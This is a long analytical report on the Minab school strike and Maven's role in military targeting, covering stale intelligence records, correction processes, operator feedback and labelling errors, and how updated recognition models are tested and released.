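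Three sources told CNN that the military's target-development platform contained repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials disregarded them. Common Dreams reports that, according to two of the sources, senior commanders disregarded the alerts out of "expediency", because they did not want to delay delivering target lists at the start of the war.

According to Common Dreams, the messages were about the age of the intelligence behind the target list, not about the school in particular. If that is accurate, they were weak warnings. An alert about age that appears beside hundreds of entries doesn't show which to check first, so people can comply only by delaying the whole list or by choosing some entries to check without guidance. An alert that somebody had reported a school at this address would have been much harder to ignore.

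Another record, the US military's no-strike list of places such as schools and hospitals, might have protected the building. A former Pentagon official quoted by TribLive said the list was known to be out of date, and that updates stopped after cuts to the office responsible.

### The dispute over cause

Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame the people who gather intelligence, analyse satellite photographs and build target lists over many years. The base was a "deliberate" target, one that planners choose well in advance, and it had probably been on Central Command's list for a long time, so no software was needed to find it. Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because a closer look at the images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school, which Reuters found in Iranian business listings.

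Officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review gave Bloomberg a different emphasis in September. By Erfan's account, they named overreliance on AI as a contributing cause, along with outdated intelligence and staff cuts. An order for an extensive assault came in late February, and Maven cut the work of building and vetting target lists from hours to minutes. The force struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, ten times what was possible before Maven, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not flag Minab. Erfan writes a partisan newsletter, and the article's title overstates its content by claiming that the Pentagon blames AI. In the article itself, AI is one of three causes and the Pentagon has made no official statement.

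Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike.

Military experts told Albergotti that planners would have removed the building from the target list if the database had described it as a school. The speed of the campaign would then not have mattered. The entry would still have been wrong if the planners had worked without Maven, and a long-standing fixed target could have been on the first day's list even in a much slower war. The strike therefore would not have happened without the wrong record, which came from people and from databases that nobody had connected.

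AI is relevant to whether anyone would have caught the error in time. If staff assumed the intelligence was sound because Maven gave no warning, they made an error of omission. Palantir's defence makes this worse for the military. If checking the age of intelligence was not part of the software's job, those staff were relying on a check that did not exist, and somebody should have told them.

Bloomberg's sources said Maven raised no flag, which is harder to reconcile with CNN's sources, who described alerts inside the targeting platform. The two groups may mean different software, or the alerts may have concerned the whole list rather than this site. The access logs for the Minab entry could resolve this, since they should show who opened it, for how long, with which images, and what warnings appeared on the screen.

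Within a week of the strike, the military completed the first two stages of its standard damage assessment, which establish whether a strike hit the intended target and what it damaged. In July, leaders still had not ordered the third stage, a review of the underlying intelligence (Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). Egypt Independent quotes an official who attributed the delay in the wider investigation to the need to examine failures that went back years. That is a fair reason for a slow report, but a poor one for postponing a review that could reveal other entries with the same fault while the war was still going on.

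More recently, former officials told O'Connor that the AI-supported systems had largely worked as programmed, and that the people behind them may be unable to keep up. This agrees with most of the earlier accounts, but it leaves out that commanders chose the pace when they decided how many targets to strike on the first day and how much checking to skip.

### What changed by September 2026

After the strike, Palantir worked with Central Command and the Pentagon office responsible for Maven to make dozens of changes to the software, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts determine whether a building has a military or civilian use. Central Command has added more public information to its targeting process and tightened its procedures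 for reviewing and updating planned targets before a strike.

These changes address the weakness at Minab fairly directly. A comparison with public maps, which some targeting experts had proposed, might well have found the school. The success rate of the new checks is not public, but it matters here as it does for a recognition model. Suppose 20 of 1,000 planned targets are no longer what the database says, and the software flags 80% of these and 10% of the others. It raises 114 flags, of which 16 are right. At 45 minutes each, analysts need about 86 hours, or 11 eight-hour shifts, to review them. Checking every target would take 94 shifts, but checking only the flagged ones misses four wrong entries. Planners who treat an unflagged target as a verified one would repeat the mistake that Central Command's staff reportedly made in February.

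Many schools and clinics in poor or closed countries appear on no online map, so the lack of a public listing shows very little about a building. An enemy who learns of the check can also list a barracks as a kindergarten, so a listing is only a good reason to look again.

More seriously, Maven cannot correct the authoritative databases after an entry is flagged, The Yeshiva World reports. Pentagon officials stress that it also does not select or remove targets by itself. These limits make sense because software that could rewrite the official record might delete a real missile site on the basis of a planted map listing, and every user would receive the error at once.

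But it means that a flag raised in Maven, like the analyst's note of 2019, is an accurate observation in a tool that does not change the official entry. Suppose Maven flags a clinic that the database lists as a barracks, and an analyst in Central Command takes it off that week's strike list. Unless somebody also corrects MIDB, the clinic will still be listed as a barracks when the next planning team or another command draws up its own list, and the new checks will have to catch the same error each time.

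### What a correction path needs

A working correction process starts with one authoritative record. Analysts can keep using whatever tools suit their work, but when one of them records that a site's use has changed, the tool should send a request to correct the official entry, citing its identifying number. According to Manson, an unpublished Pentagon targeting document, revised in April 2026, similarly calls for everyone in joint targeting to share standardised intelligence about targets instead of depending on local databases, but it also acknowledges that there is no single solution yet for connecting the systems.

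Each entry also needs an owner, a named office with the authority to change it. At Minab, the DIA supplied the data, while Central Command kept the target list and produced the coordinates. Nobody has said publicly which office was responsible for catching the error. With two offices involved, each can reasonably assume the other is checking.

The owner needs a deadline, and the request should have an effect before then. A credible report of a school could put the entry on hold at once, so that planners can see it but cannot add it to a strike list. The owner might then have 14 days to obtain a new image and decide. If the owner missed the deadline, the case would go to a more senior officer and the hold would remain. Some reports will be mistaken and some held sites will be real targets, so a commander who cannot wait should be able to lift the hold, but only by signing a statement of the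 reason. Anyone determined to ignore the warnings in February could still have done so, but they would have had to sign for the decision.

An expiry date on each entry protects against changes that nobody reports. If 1% of sites change their use each year, the share of entries that are wrong t years after the last check is 1 − e^(−0.01t). This is nearly 7% after seven years, or 68 sites on a list of 1,000. With yearly checks, the average entry would have been checked six months ago, and only about five would be wrong. The real rate of change is unknown and surely differs between a desert airfield and a compound in a growing town, so expiry dates should vary by site.

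Minab also shows how an expiry date can fail. Reviewers revalidated the site several times, and each review could have renewed the date without adding new evidence. An entry therefore needs to show both when it was last reviewed and when its newest evidence was collected, and the expiry date should depend on when that evidence was collected. The record for Minab might then have read "reviewed 2025, newest image 2019", and the entry would have expired however often people approved it.

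Checking 20,000 entries once a year at 45 minutes each takes 15,000 hours, the work of nine or ten full-time analysts. The North Korean update suggests that the full workload is larger, because satellites have to take new pictures first. A force with too few analysts for yearly checks everywhere can let entries in quiet regions expire and refresh them when tension rises, provided that expired entries stay off strike lists until analysts have refreshed them. Otherwise, it risks a repeat of February, when a large campaign began within days of the order and the analysts could not update everything in time.

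Correcting the official entry does not correct the copies planners have already made. The old information may remain in a strike list, a mission plan and the coordinates loaded into a missile. Everyone who used the old entry has to be told about the change, which is possible only if the database records who took a copy. Each copy should also carry the entry's version number, so that software can compare it with the current version shortly before launch and stop the mission if they differ. The correction may also be useful for retraining the recognition model, but the database should be corrected without waiting for that.

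Finally, the person who reported the error should get a receipt when the owner receives the request and another when the owner has decided. If a correction passes through five people and each passes it on 90% of the time, only 59% of corrections arrive. If the analyst notices that no receipt has come and sends the report again, the share rises to 83%, and a third attempt raises it to 93%. These figures assume that each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others. A note in a tool with no link to the database will fail every time, but the missing receipt still gives the analyst a reason to phone.

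The public accounts allow a rough reconstruction of where the Minab note stopped.

| Requirement | What reportedly happened at Minab |
|---|---|
| One authoritative record | The analyst wrote the note in a tool with no link to MIDB, and it went no further |
| An owner | No office with authority over the entry is known to have received the note |
| A deadline | None is known, and at least six years passed |
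| An expiry date | Reviewers revalidated the entry on old images, and alerts about the age of the intelligence did not block its use |
| Notice to users | With no correction in MIDB there was nothing to send, and Central Command made its coordinates from the old data |
| A receipt | None is known, so the analyst may have believed that the note had done its job |

The note stopped at the first row. If the tool had been linked to MIDB, an owner could have compared images from before and after the wall, divided the compound into a base and a school, and added the school to the no-strike list, probably within weeks. Even without the link, a receipt could have helped by showing the analyst in 2019 that the note had led to no change.

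Only the expiry date would have worked if the analyst had never noticed the school. In February 2026, when the note was long forgotten, it would also have kept the site off the list until somebody had looked at a new picture.

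## Turning corrections into training data

In 1988, Wentworth, Gercken and colleagues applied for a US Army patent on a target recognizer that a technician could teach in the field. In *Field programmable aided target recognizer trainer* (US patent 4903309, granted in 1990), a detector picks out likely targets in a thermal image while the technician marks targets on the same image with a mouse or joystick. The system stores a target's signature only when the detector and the technician pick substantially the same coordinates. It then checks the stored signature by using it to find the target again.

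This rule keeps out of the signature library a warm rock that only the detector picked, or empty ground that the technician selected by a slip of the joystick. But the technician and the detector can agree on where an object is and both be wrong about what it is. If both pick the drilling rig, the system stores a rig's signature as a launcher's. The second search still succeeds, because it only tests whether the system can find the same object again. The design includes a keyboard for changing a wrong label, but this helps only if the technician notices the error.

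The system also cannot learn from this rule to recognize a launcher under a net if the detector never picks it out, however often the technician marks it. The same circuitry detects targets and produces their signatures, so it cannot supply a signature for an object it overlooks. Wentworth and colleagues expected very few misses or false alarms because of this shared circuitry, but for misses it is a reason to expect the opposite. Much of today's feedback has the same limits, because operators mostly respond to objects that the model has already picked out.

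### From a click to a labelled example

A labelled example consists of a picture, a box around an object and the object's name. When an operator responds to a detection, the software already has the picture and the box. If the model has labelled a truck "rocket launcher" and the operator accepts, that label becomes the name. If the operator rejects it, the example has no name until somebody enters the right one, such as "drilling rig". Sometimes neither accepting nor rejecting the label is right. Roboflow's *Detections feedback in Vision Events* describes a civilian product in which operators can mark an event as correct, incorrect or inconclusive, and then send the incorrect and inconclusive ones to retraining.

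During retraining, the optimisation procedure compares the model's scores with the stored name and computes a penalty, usually

penalty = −ln(score of the stored name)

Suppose engineers have added "drilling rig" to the model's list, and the model at first gives the truck a score of 0.80 for "rocket launcher" and 0.02 for "drilling rig". If the operator accepted the detection, the penalty is 0.22, and the procedure raises the launcher score slightly. If the operator entered "drilling rig", the penalty is 3.9, and the procedure makes a much larger change, lowering the launcher score.

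Over many similar pictures, the total penalty is lowest when each name's score equals the share of pictures labelled with that name. If operators accept 70 of 100 rigs as launchers and correct the other 30, retraining moves the launcher score for such pictures towards 0.70. That is the threshold in the farmyard case, so many rigs would still appear on the screen after 30 valid corrections. Engineers usually mix new examples with old ones, because a model retrained only on rigs can get worse at recognising other objects. They also test the retrained model before releasing it.

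A correction to a signature library needs no retraining. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) applies the same idea to visual inspection by letting the quality engineers who already review the errors edit the system's stored picture of what is normal. However, a mistaken edit also takes effect at once. Researchers at the engineering company Draper changed what a recognizer looks for by typing a description, such as the shape and colour of an artillery shell. According to Draper's *Finding Novel Targets on the Fly*, the system found most of the unexploded ordnance in a US Navy competition but had some difficulty telling similar types apart. A written description of a rocket launcher might also fit a drilling rig fairly well.

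Armed forces are now collecting labels on a large scale. The US agency that runs Maven's image recognition wants to turn more of its analysts' structured observations into labels and send the models more analyst feedback (NGA, *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*). In August 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry gave Ukrainian companies access to five million annotated battlefield frames, most of them from its Delta combat system (InternetUA, *Міноборони відкрило доступ до 5 млн кадрів із поля бою*, 2026). British companies gained access in September (Livingstone, *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, 2026). The US Navy has awarded a contract worth up to $100 million for software that can teach underwater drones to identify new types of mines within days (Stone, Reuters, 2026).

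Soldiers have little time to label data in a fight. *Minimizing data requirements for soldier-interactive AI/ML applications through opportunistic sensing* (Lance, Larkin and colleagues, 2020) therefore proposes getting labels from what soldiers are already doing. This takes less effort, but a soldier's action shows only what the soldier believed at the time.

### What the feedback log shows

Suppose a system produces 1,000 detections, of which 100 are wrong. The operator rejects 30 of the wrong ones and 18 of the 900 correct ones.

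| | Detection correct | Detection wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator accepted | 882 | 70 | 952 |
| Operator rejected | 18 | 30 | 48 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The log contains 48 rejections, which suggests an error rate of 4.8%, but the true rate is 10%. Of the 952 confirmed labels, 70 (7.4%) are false. Of the 48 corrections, 18 (37.5%) are mistaken, and each of these trains the model to classify a real launcher as something else. Review has therefore reduced the number of wrong labels only from 100 to 88, but all 1,000 now look as if a person has verified them.

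A catch rate of 30% is low but plausible for errors that take understanding to spot. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 online workers checked figures that an AI had supposedly copied from companies' emissions tables. The researchers had planted the errors. Workers caught 82% of spelling errors, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of errors that broke the definitions in the instructions. Telling a rig from a launcher is probably closer to applying a definition than to spotting a wrong digit.

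Beck and colleagues also required half of the workers to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one. These workers rejected fewer figures, so they accepted more wrong ones but rejected fewer correct ones, and their overall accuracy was about the same. Requiring operators to name the object may therefore reduce the 18 mistaken corrections and increase the 70 accepted errors. A bonus for the most accurate workers made no consistent difference. Workers who were sceptical of AI caught more of its errors.

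A simple formula links the log to the truth. If e is the true error rate, c the share of errors the operator catches and r the share of correct detections the operator wrongly rejects, then

logged error rate = c × e + r × (1 − e)

In the example, this is 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.048. If the operator tires and catches only 10% of the errors, the logged rate falls to 2.8%, and the model seems to have improved. A unit can estimate c and r by inserting test cases with known answers, then solve for the true rate:

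e = (logged error rate − r) / (c − r)

This gives 0.028 / 0.28, or 10%. The estimate is good only if operators handle the test cases as they handle real detections.

Missed objects never enter the log, but they can still do harm. When the pictures are used for training, a launcher without a box around it counts as background, and the model learns to ignore it. Unmarked objects are common in training data. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) re-annotated four widely used collections of photographs. In COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, they found 16,219 objects that the original annotators had not marked and only 254 with the wrong label. Many of the unmarked objects were small. Among larger objects that the new annotators were surer about, 2,685 were unmarked and 98 had the wrong label.

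### Choosing which pictures to label

Suppose a unit has 100,000 unlabelled pictures, and its analysts can label 500 a week. Active learning is a way of choosing the 500 that should improve the model most. *Portable Active Learning for Object Detection* (2026) describes the usual cycle. Engineers train a model on a small set of labelled pictures, the software selects the most informative unlabelled ones, people label them, and the engineers retrain the model on the enlarged set.

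One simple method is to choose the pictures whose two highest scores are closest together, as some systems do when deciding which detections to send to a person. This resolves uncertain cases efficiently, but it tends to miss mistakes made with high confidence, such as the drilling rig.

An older US Army experiment shows both effects. Marathe, Files and colleagues (2017), in *Heterogeneous Systems for Information-Variable Environments (HIVE)*, used a classifier that read volunteers' brain signals to work out which images in a rapid series contained targets. When people labelled the low-confidence images by hand, the error rate fell. But when the classifier worked alone, it often misclassified one group of harmless images, regardless of its confidence.

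*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) points out that much of the theory also assumes that whoever supplies the labels is always right. Pictures that are hard for the model to label will often be hard for people too, so the selected 500 may contain more labelling errors than a random 500 would.

A unit can protect itself by dividing the week's work. It might choose 250 pictures because the model is uncertain about them, 150 because they resemble known failures, and 100 at random. *The Achilles Heel of AI* (2025), a guide to labelling imagery for high-stakes uses, similarly allows each batch to include archived pictures that people flagged while reviewing a model's failures. Only the random 100 can show how common each error is, though they will probably improve the model more slowly than the others.

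### Adding look-alikes

The obvious way to stop the model from mistaking the rig for a target is to train it on more examples of rigs. Engineers use the term "hard negative" for a harmless object that the model mistakes for a target, and many training methods collect such examples on purpose.

The best recent test with military data found no benefit from retraining a model on harmless images that resemble targets. Zimmerman, Bobe and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers*, trained a model to find man-made objects in sonar images of the seabed, where boulders and outcrops can look much like targets. They then retrained it on all the known targets plus the 5,000 harmless images that the model rated most like targets. For comparison, they retrained the same model with 5,000 randomly chosen harmless images instead. With the threshold set to find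 85% of the 431 targets in the test, the model produced an average of 675 false alarms after retraining with the look-alikes and 637 after retraining with the random images, compared with 643 before retraining. These differences are well within the variation between training runs.

Zimmerman and colleagues explain that they picked the look-alikes from pictures the model had already learned from. An operator's rejections may be more useful because they come from new pictures that the model got wrong, but the experiment did not test this.

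Training on look-alikes has helped in other fields. In *Breakout-picker* (2026), it reduced false alarms from a model that finds damage in borehole walls. But all of the look-alikes came from one dataset, and other kinds could still fool the model. A model trained on thirty pictures of one rig in one farmyard would probably learn to recognize that farmyard rather than rigs in general. The unit needs pictures of several makes of rig, taken in different seasons and from different angles. It also needs enough pictures of launchers that the model does not start to label every long cylinder as a rig.

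When a recognizer searches for whatever the user names, adding a category may be enough to correct an error. *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (2026) reports that some models looking for people in forests marked belongings as "person". Adding belongings as separate categories greatly reduced these false alarms for several models, but the effect depended on the model. Belongings accounted for 63 to 79% of the false "person" alarms in three models and only about 6% in another.

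### Recording why a label changed

In *Explainable Human-in-the-Loop Segmentation via Critic Feedback Signals* (2025), reviewers correct a prediction and also indicate why it was wrong, for instance because the model relied on an object's texture instead of its outline. Recording the reason makes the correction useful for other images too. If an operator notes "folded mast taken for launch tubes", engineers can search the archive for other vehicles with masts.

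Recording the reason for a correction also prevents a labelling error. Suppose a launcher drives away and the operator, seeing the empty farmyard in a newer picture, rejects the old detection. The operator has corrected the map, but the old photograph still shows a launcher. If the software labels that photograph "no launcher", retraining on it teaches the model to miss launchers. A short menu would let the operator record whether the model named the object wrongly, the object has moved, new evidence has arrived, the labelling rules have changed, or somebody clicked the wrong button. Only some of these reasons should change the training label.

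### How accepted errors return as truth

The 70 false labels in the log do more damage when engineers use them both to train the next model and to test it, because the model then scores higher for repeating the operator's mistakes.

*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) shows how far such a score can mislead. In the study, 51 high-school students judged 50 knee X-rays for arthritis, with and without help from a classifier trained on labels from the same public collection as the X-rays. The classifier's help raised the students' accuracy, measured against the collection's labels, from 60.4% to 65.3%.

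A radiologist and two trainee radiologists then graded the X-rays without seeing the old labels. They placed 23 of the 50 in a doubtful grade between healthy and arthritic. On the other 27, the classifier's help raised students' accuracy only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not statistically significant in the main analysis. Most of the original gain had come from the 23 doubtful X-rays, where the classifier moved students towards the collection's labels, which were most open to dispute there.

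An operator's record can also return to the system as if it were independent evidence. *The Abstention Protocol* (2026) describes this in a system that traces faults in computer networks. The system attributed a fault to a device, an incident database recorded that conclusion, and another service included it in a summary of the network's health. When the next fault occurred, the system treated the summary as new evidence that the same device was at fault. In real cases, this hid unrelated faults for hours, and the engineers removed such summaries from the system's inputs.

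The NGA has started to train commercial models on its own past reports, according to its director (MeriTalk, 2025). Those reports contain decades of expert judgement that no other source can supply. As more reports begin with a machine's detection, the agency will need to know which judgements analysts reached independently. Otherwise, it will be training new models partly on the output of older ones.

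### Ground truth only where someone looked

Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, a name from a 2017 study of bail. As *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains, a court can find out whether a defendant would commit a crime before trial only if the judge releases them. A program trained on released defendants has no direct evidence about those whom judges kept in jail.

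Recognition systems have a similar gap, which the model helps create. In the setting studied in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), people learn the truth only about cases that score above a threshold. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026), a paper on AI systems that screen their own possible actions, describes the worst case, in which nobody observes the outcome of a low-scoring case, so its score is never corrected. The launcher under a net, which scored 0.40, is such a case.

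The gap can make an error rate almost meaningless. Suppose patrols visit 200 of the 1,000 detections and find 20 wrong. The overall error rate would be 2% if all the others were right and 82% if they were all wrong. It would be 10% if the unvisited 800 resembled the visited 200, but they may not, because patrols go where the roads are safe and the scores are high. *Hidden Tails* (2026) calculates such ranges for rare, severe losses and ranks further checks by how much uncertainty each removes for its cost. By that reasoning, a patrol to one more high-scoring site near the base may be worth less than a drone flight over a doubtful site further away.

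When nobody can find out the truth, expert opinion is a partial substitute. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) evaluates a medical model using real outcomes for patients who have them and doctors' estimates for those whose treatment made the outcome unknowable, and it keeps the two groups separate. A recognition log should likewise record patrol findings separately from analysts' opinions.

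Strikes also produce evidence, but it is limited. According to CSIS, Maven's users can order a strike and watch its effects on surveillance feeds. The pictures can show whether the weapon hit its aim point and what it destroyed. Sometimes they also help identify the target, for instance when rocket tubes lie in the wreckage. A second explosion suggests ammunition, but a fuel tank can explode too, and fire may destroy the drill pipes that would have shown that the target was a drilling rig.

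A hit does not prove that the detection was correct. Software that counted every destroyed target as a correct detection would have recorded the school in Minab as a confirmed naval base.

Wreckage is also difficult for the models. In 2023, an NGA official said the agency had not typically trained its models to recognise destroyed equipment, but had begun to do so because of the war in Ukraine (C4ISRNET's *Geospatial-intelligence agency making strides on Project Maven AI*). If annotators label a burnt truck as whatever the target list said it was, any misidentification that led to the strike will be repeated in the training data.

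Suppose a unit strikes 60 objects it had confirmed as launchers. Later pictures show that 12 were launchers and three were other vehicles, but leave the other 45 unidentified. If the unit counts those 45 as correct, its error rate is 5%. The rate among the 15 identified objects is 20%, but the rate among the rest may differ because some wrecks are easier to identify than others. The 45 should be logged as "identity not established". The strikes also can't show what the unit overlooked, because it only struck objects it had found.

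### Searching where the model found things before

A unit naturally sends its drones where they have found launchers. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and Neville (2017) studied the same habit in police work. They proved with a mathematical model that software that learns from the crimes police discover can keep sending officers back to the same neighbourhoods, whatever the true crime rates.

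Suppose launchers are equally common in two valleys, and a flight over either has a 50% chance of finding one. In the first week, five flights over the northern valley find three launchers, and five over the southern valley find two. The unit then sends all ten weekly flights north. Over the next nine weeks it can expect about 45 more finds there, so the commander sees a log with about 48 finds in the north and two in the south, or 96% in one valley. The model also receives nearly all its new pictures from the north, and may get worse at recognising launchers against southern terrain.

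Dividing the number of finds by the number of flights removes most of the illusion. The rates are then 51% (48 finds in 95 flights) and 40% (two in five), and five flights are far too few to show a difference. Ensign and colleagues found a way to adjust the input data so that the software can learn the true rates. They also found that crime reports from residents weaken the loop but do not remove it. For a military unit, the equivalent would be reports from patrols or other sensors that the model did not direct.

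The unit can also assign some flights, say one in ten, by lottery instead of by the model, so that every area has some chance of a visit. To estimate totals, engineers divide each find by the probability that the unit would search that area, so a launcher found in an area with a 2% chance of a visit counts as 50. Most of the lottery flights will find less than those the model assigns, and a few finds with such large weights can make the estimate jump from week to week.

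### Remedies and their costs

Independent adjudication reduces the errors in both the logged rejections and the logged acceptances. Two people name the object without seeing the model's label, the operator's answer or each other's, and a third settles any disagreement. At three minutes per person, checking the 48 rejections takes two people a total of 4.8 hours and could recover most of the 18 launchers. Checking all 952 acceptances would take 95 hours, but checking a random 200 would take 20 hours and reveal about 15 of the 70 false labels, enough for a rough estimate of the rest.

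But annotators may agree on a wrong label because they share a bias. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels from people and AI systems, starts from this problem. Its possible decisions include inspecting the case again, replacing the label, sending the case to arbitration and leaving it unresolved. If the only picture of the rig is the misleading one from above, the case should stay unresolved and out of the training data until other evidence arrives.

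With more annotators, a unit can at least measure how uncertain a label is. Penquitt and colleagues collected at least 11 answers for each object and 11 more for ambiguous ones. As the label, they used the share of annotators who gave each answer instead of a single answer. If seven of 11 analysts say "launcher", the model trains towards a score of 0.64 for "launcher". At three minutes per answer, 11 answers take 33 minutes of analysts' time per object, so a unit can do this only for a small set. Penquitt and colleagues also showed the annotators a proposed name, and in some of the collections this made them more likely to choose it, which is another reason to hide the proposed label from annotators.

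That small set can become a protected reference set of cases with the best available ground truth, which engineers use only for measurement and never for training or for setting thresholds. It has to include harmless objects and objects the model missed, or it will overstate the model's accuracy as the log does. Its size limits how precise the measurements are. With 100 launchers, a measured detection rate of 90% has a margin of error of about six percentage points. The unit can't use these pictures, its best-labelled ones, for training, and it has to keep adding new ones as equipment and terrain change. Experts may also disagree about what belongs in the set. The readers in Baltay and colleagues' study scored only 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, so neither their labels nor those in the original collection can be assumed to be true.

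To find what a model missed, people have to search the images without its help. Penquitt and colleagues had experts review 500 or 600 images from each collection, and found that the original annotators had missed between 11% and 42% of the visible objects. After re-annotation, 4 to 12% were still missing. Software that looks for labelling errors had worked well on artificial errors but did poorly on these real ones. Armed forces that publish detection rates need the same kind of search, because calculating a rate requires counting the targets the system missed. According to InternetUA, Ukraine's ministry says the system trained on its battlefield frames finds 70% of enemy targets.

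In the earlier example with a strict threshold, an analyst needed 2.7 hours to find one missed object by random search, so collecting 30 would take about 80 hours. Searching near known roads and bases is faster, but the unit then has to record how it chose those places, because the finds no longer represent the whole area. The sample should also include detections that operators rejected, since some of them are real objects.

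Finally, each label should record who or what supplied it, on what evidence, with which version of the model, and whether the person had seen the model's answer first. Engineers can then keep labels that merely repeat a model's output out of the reference set, and can withdraw everything that depended on one bad photograph. These records also help limit the damage if an enemy plants false data. Software can fill in most of the fields, which matters because the workers Beck and colleagues studied rejected fewer answers when rejecting one took more effort. The operator in the farmyard case should only have to choose a reason and, if they know what the object is, type "drilling rig".

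## Testing and releasing an updated model or library

After an operator enters the label "drilling rig", engineers can add a rig to the signature library or retrain the recognition model on pictures of rigs. Either change can also alter how the system labels tanks, cranes and buses, even though nobody had reported problems with those labels. Engineers therefore have to test much more than the error they set out to fix, and the units that receive the update need to know what else has changed.

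### More signatures, more false matches

Every signature in a library gives an object one more chance to match the wrong thing. If each signature has a probability p of falsely matching a given object, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of N signatures does so is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If the chance p of a false match with any one signature is 1 in 10,000, a library of 100 signatures has a 1% chance of producing at least one false match. The chance rises to 10% with 1,000 signatures and 39% with 5,000. To bring it back to 1% with 5,000 signatures, engineers would have to require a match close enough to reduce p to about 1 in 500,000. The system would then miss more real launchers that differ slightly from their stored signatures.

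False matches are rarely independent, though. Suppose the 5,000 signatures fall into 100 groups, each with 50 nearly identical signatures of one object. A rig that falsely matches one launcher signature will probably match most of the others in its group, so the chance of at least one false match stays close to 1%. But an operator who sees that 40 signatures matched could easily count them as 40 separate pieces of evidence, when they all come from the same mistake.

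Objects also differ in how easily they match. Suppose one object in 100 is a look-alike, such as a rig, with a 1% chance of matching any given signature, and the rest never match anything. The average p is still 1 in 10,000. With 5,000 signatures, only about 1% of all objects get a false match, but nearly every look-alike does. The formula shows that adding signatures can increase false matches, but it can't reliably predict by how much, so engineers have to measure the effect on real pictures.

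Adding signatures can also reduce errors. If the system returns the closest match, adding a drilling rig's signature lets it match rigs to that instead of to a launcher. Engineers can also load only the signatures of equipment likely to be in the theatre, much as the British inquiry into the Patriot shootdown wanted criteria tailored to Iraq. With 500 local signatures, the formula gives a 5% chance of a false match. But the system then cannot recognise a launcher that the enemy has just imported.

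### Forgetting

In a learned model, all the labels depend on the same internal numbers, so adjusting those numbers to recognize rigs can make the model worse at recognizing other objects. Engineers call this catastrophic forgetting. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described an extreme case in 1989. They taught a small neural network to add one to other digits, and it lost most of that ability when they then trained it to add two.

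The usual remedy is to mix old pictures into the new training data, but a random mix may include too few pictures of rare objects for the model to keep recognizing them. Suppose 40 of the 100,000 pictures in an archive show a rare radar. If engineers mix in a random 5% of the archive, they can expect only two pictures of the radar, which may not be enough. It is safer to include a minimum number of pictures of every type of object. This works only if somebody has kept the old pictures and their labels, and if the armed force has the right to reuse them.

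### Harm behind a better average

Suppose engineers test an old and a new model on 10,000 vehicles, 500 of which are buses.

| | Vehicles | Errors, old model | Errors, new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buses | 500 | 25 (5%) | 100 (20%) |
| Other vehicles | 9,500 | 775 (8.2%) | 500 (5.3%) |
| Total | 10,000 | 800 (8%) | 600 (6%) |

The update removes a quarter of all errors but makes errors on buses four times as common. If the new model mistakes the buses for rocket launchers, the update has made the system more dangerous to civilians.

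The new model may not be more accurate in use. If people are fleeing a town by bus, 2,000 of 10,000 vehicles there might be buses. At the same error rates, the new model would make about 820 errors and the old one about 750. The new model makes more errors overall wherever buses make up more than about 16% of the traffic.

To find such harm before release, engineers have to break the results down by type of object and by condition. Twenty types in five conditions, such as snow, darkness and partial cover, make 100 groups. With 100 pictures in each group, analysts have to label 10,000 pictures to a high standard. The results are still rough, because an error rate of 5% measured on 100 pictures has a margin of error of about four percentage points.

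Running both models on the same pictures makes the comparison more precise. Suppose that on 100 pictures of buses in snow, the models are both right or both wrong on 88. On the other 12, the old model is right ten times and the new one twice. If the models were equally good, a split this bad or worse for the new one would occur about 2% of the time. If engineers compare the models on 100 such groups of pictures, a couple of groups could look this bad by chance, so engineers should test the suspicious groups again on fresh pictures.

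Somebody should decide before the test which losses of accuracy would block a release. Otherwise, a team that has spent three months on a new model will find reasons to excuse them. One possible rule is that errors on buses, ambulances and other civilian vehicles may not rise measurably in any condition, while a small loss of accuracy on an obsolete tank is acceptable if the total number of errors falls. Teams also tend to try many candidate versions on the same test set and release the one with the best score, which is partly due to luck. The chosen version therefore needs a final test on pictures that weren't used to choose it.

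Engineers can then run the new version beside the old one on live images, while the operator sees only the old version's output. If the system produces 10,000 detections a day and the two versions disagree on 3% of them, analysts have 300 cases to review, which takes two and a half hours at 30 seconds each. This trial uses the terrain and traffic that the unit faces, but it does not reveal objects that both versions miss.

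### Updates and what operators have learned

An update that passes all these tests can still make operators worse at their job. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) showed this with online workers who played an assembly-line game. An AI called Marvin classified objects as defective or not. Accepting its answer earned a worker 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong. Workers could instead have the correct answer computed, which earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so workers who always accepted its answers would break even on average. To make money, they had to learn where Marvin failed, for instance on blue squares.

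Halfway through 150 rounds, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. Workers did better if the remaining errors still followed the old pattern, for instance occurring only on small blue squares. If the update introduced errors outside that pattern, workers did worse than those whose Marvin had stayed at 80%.

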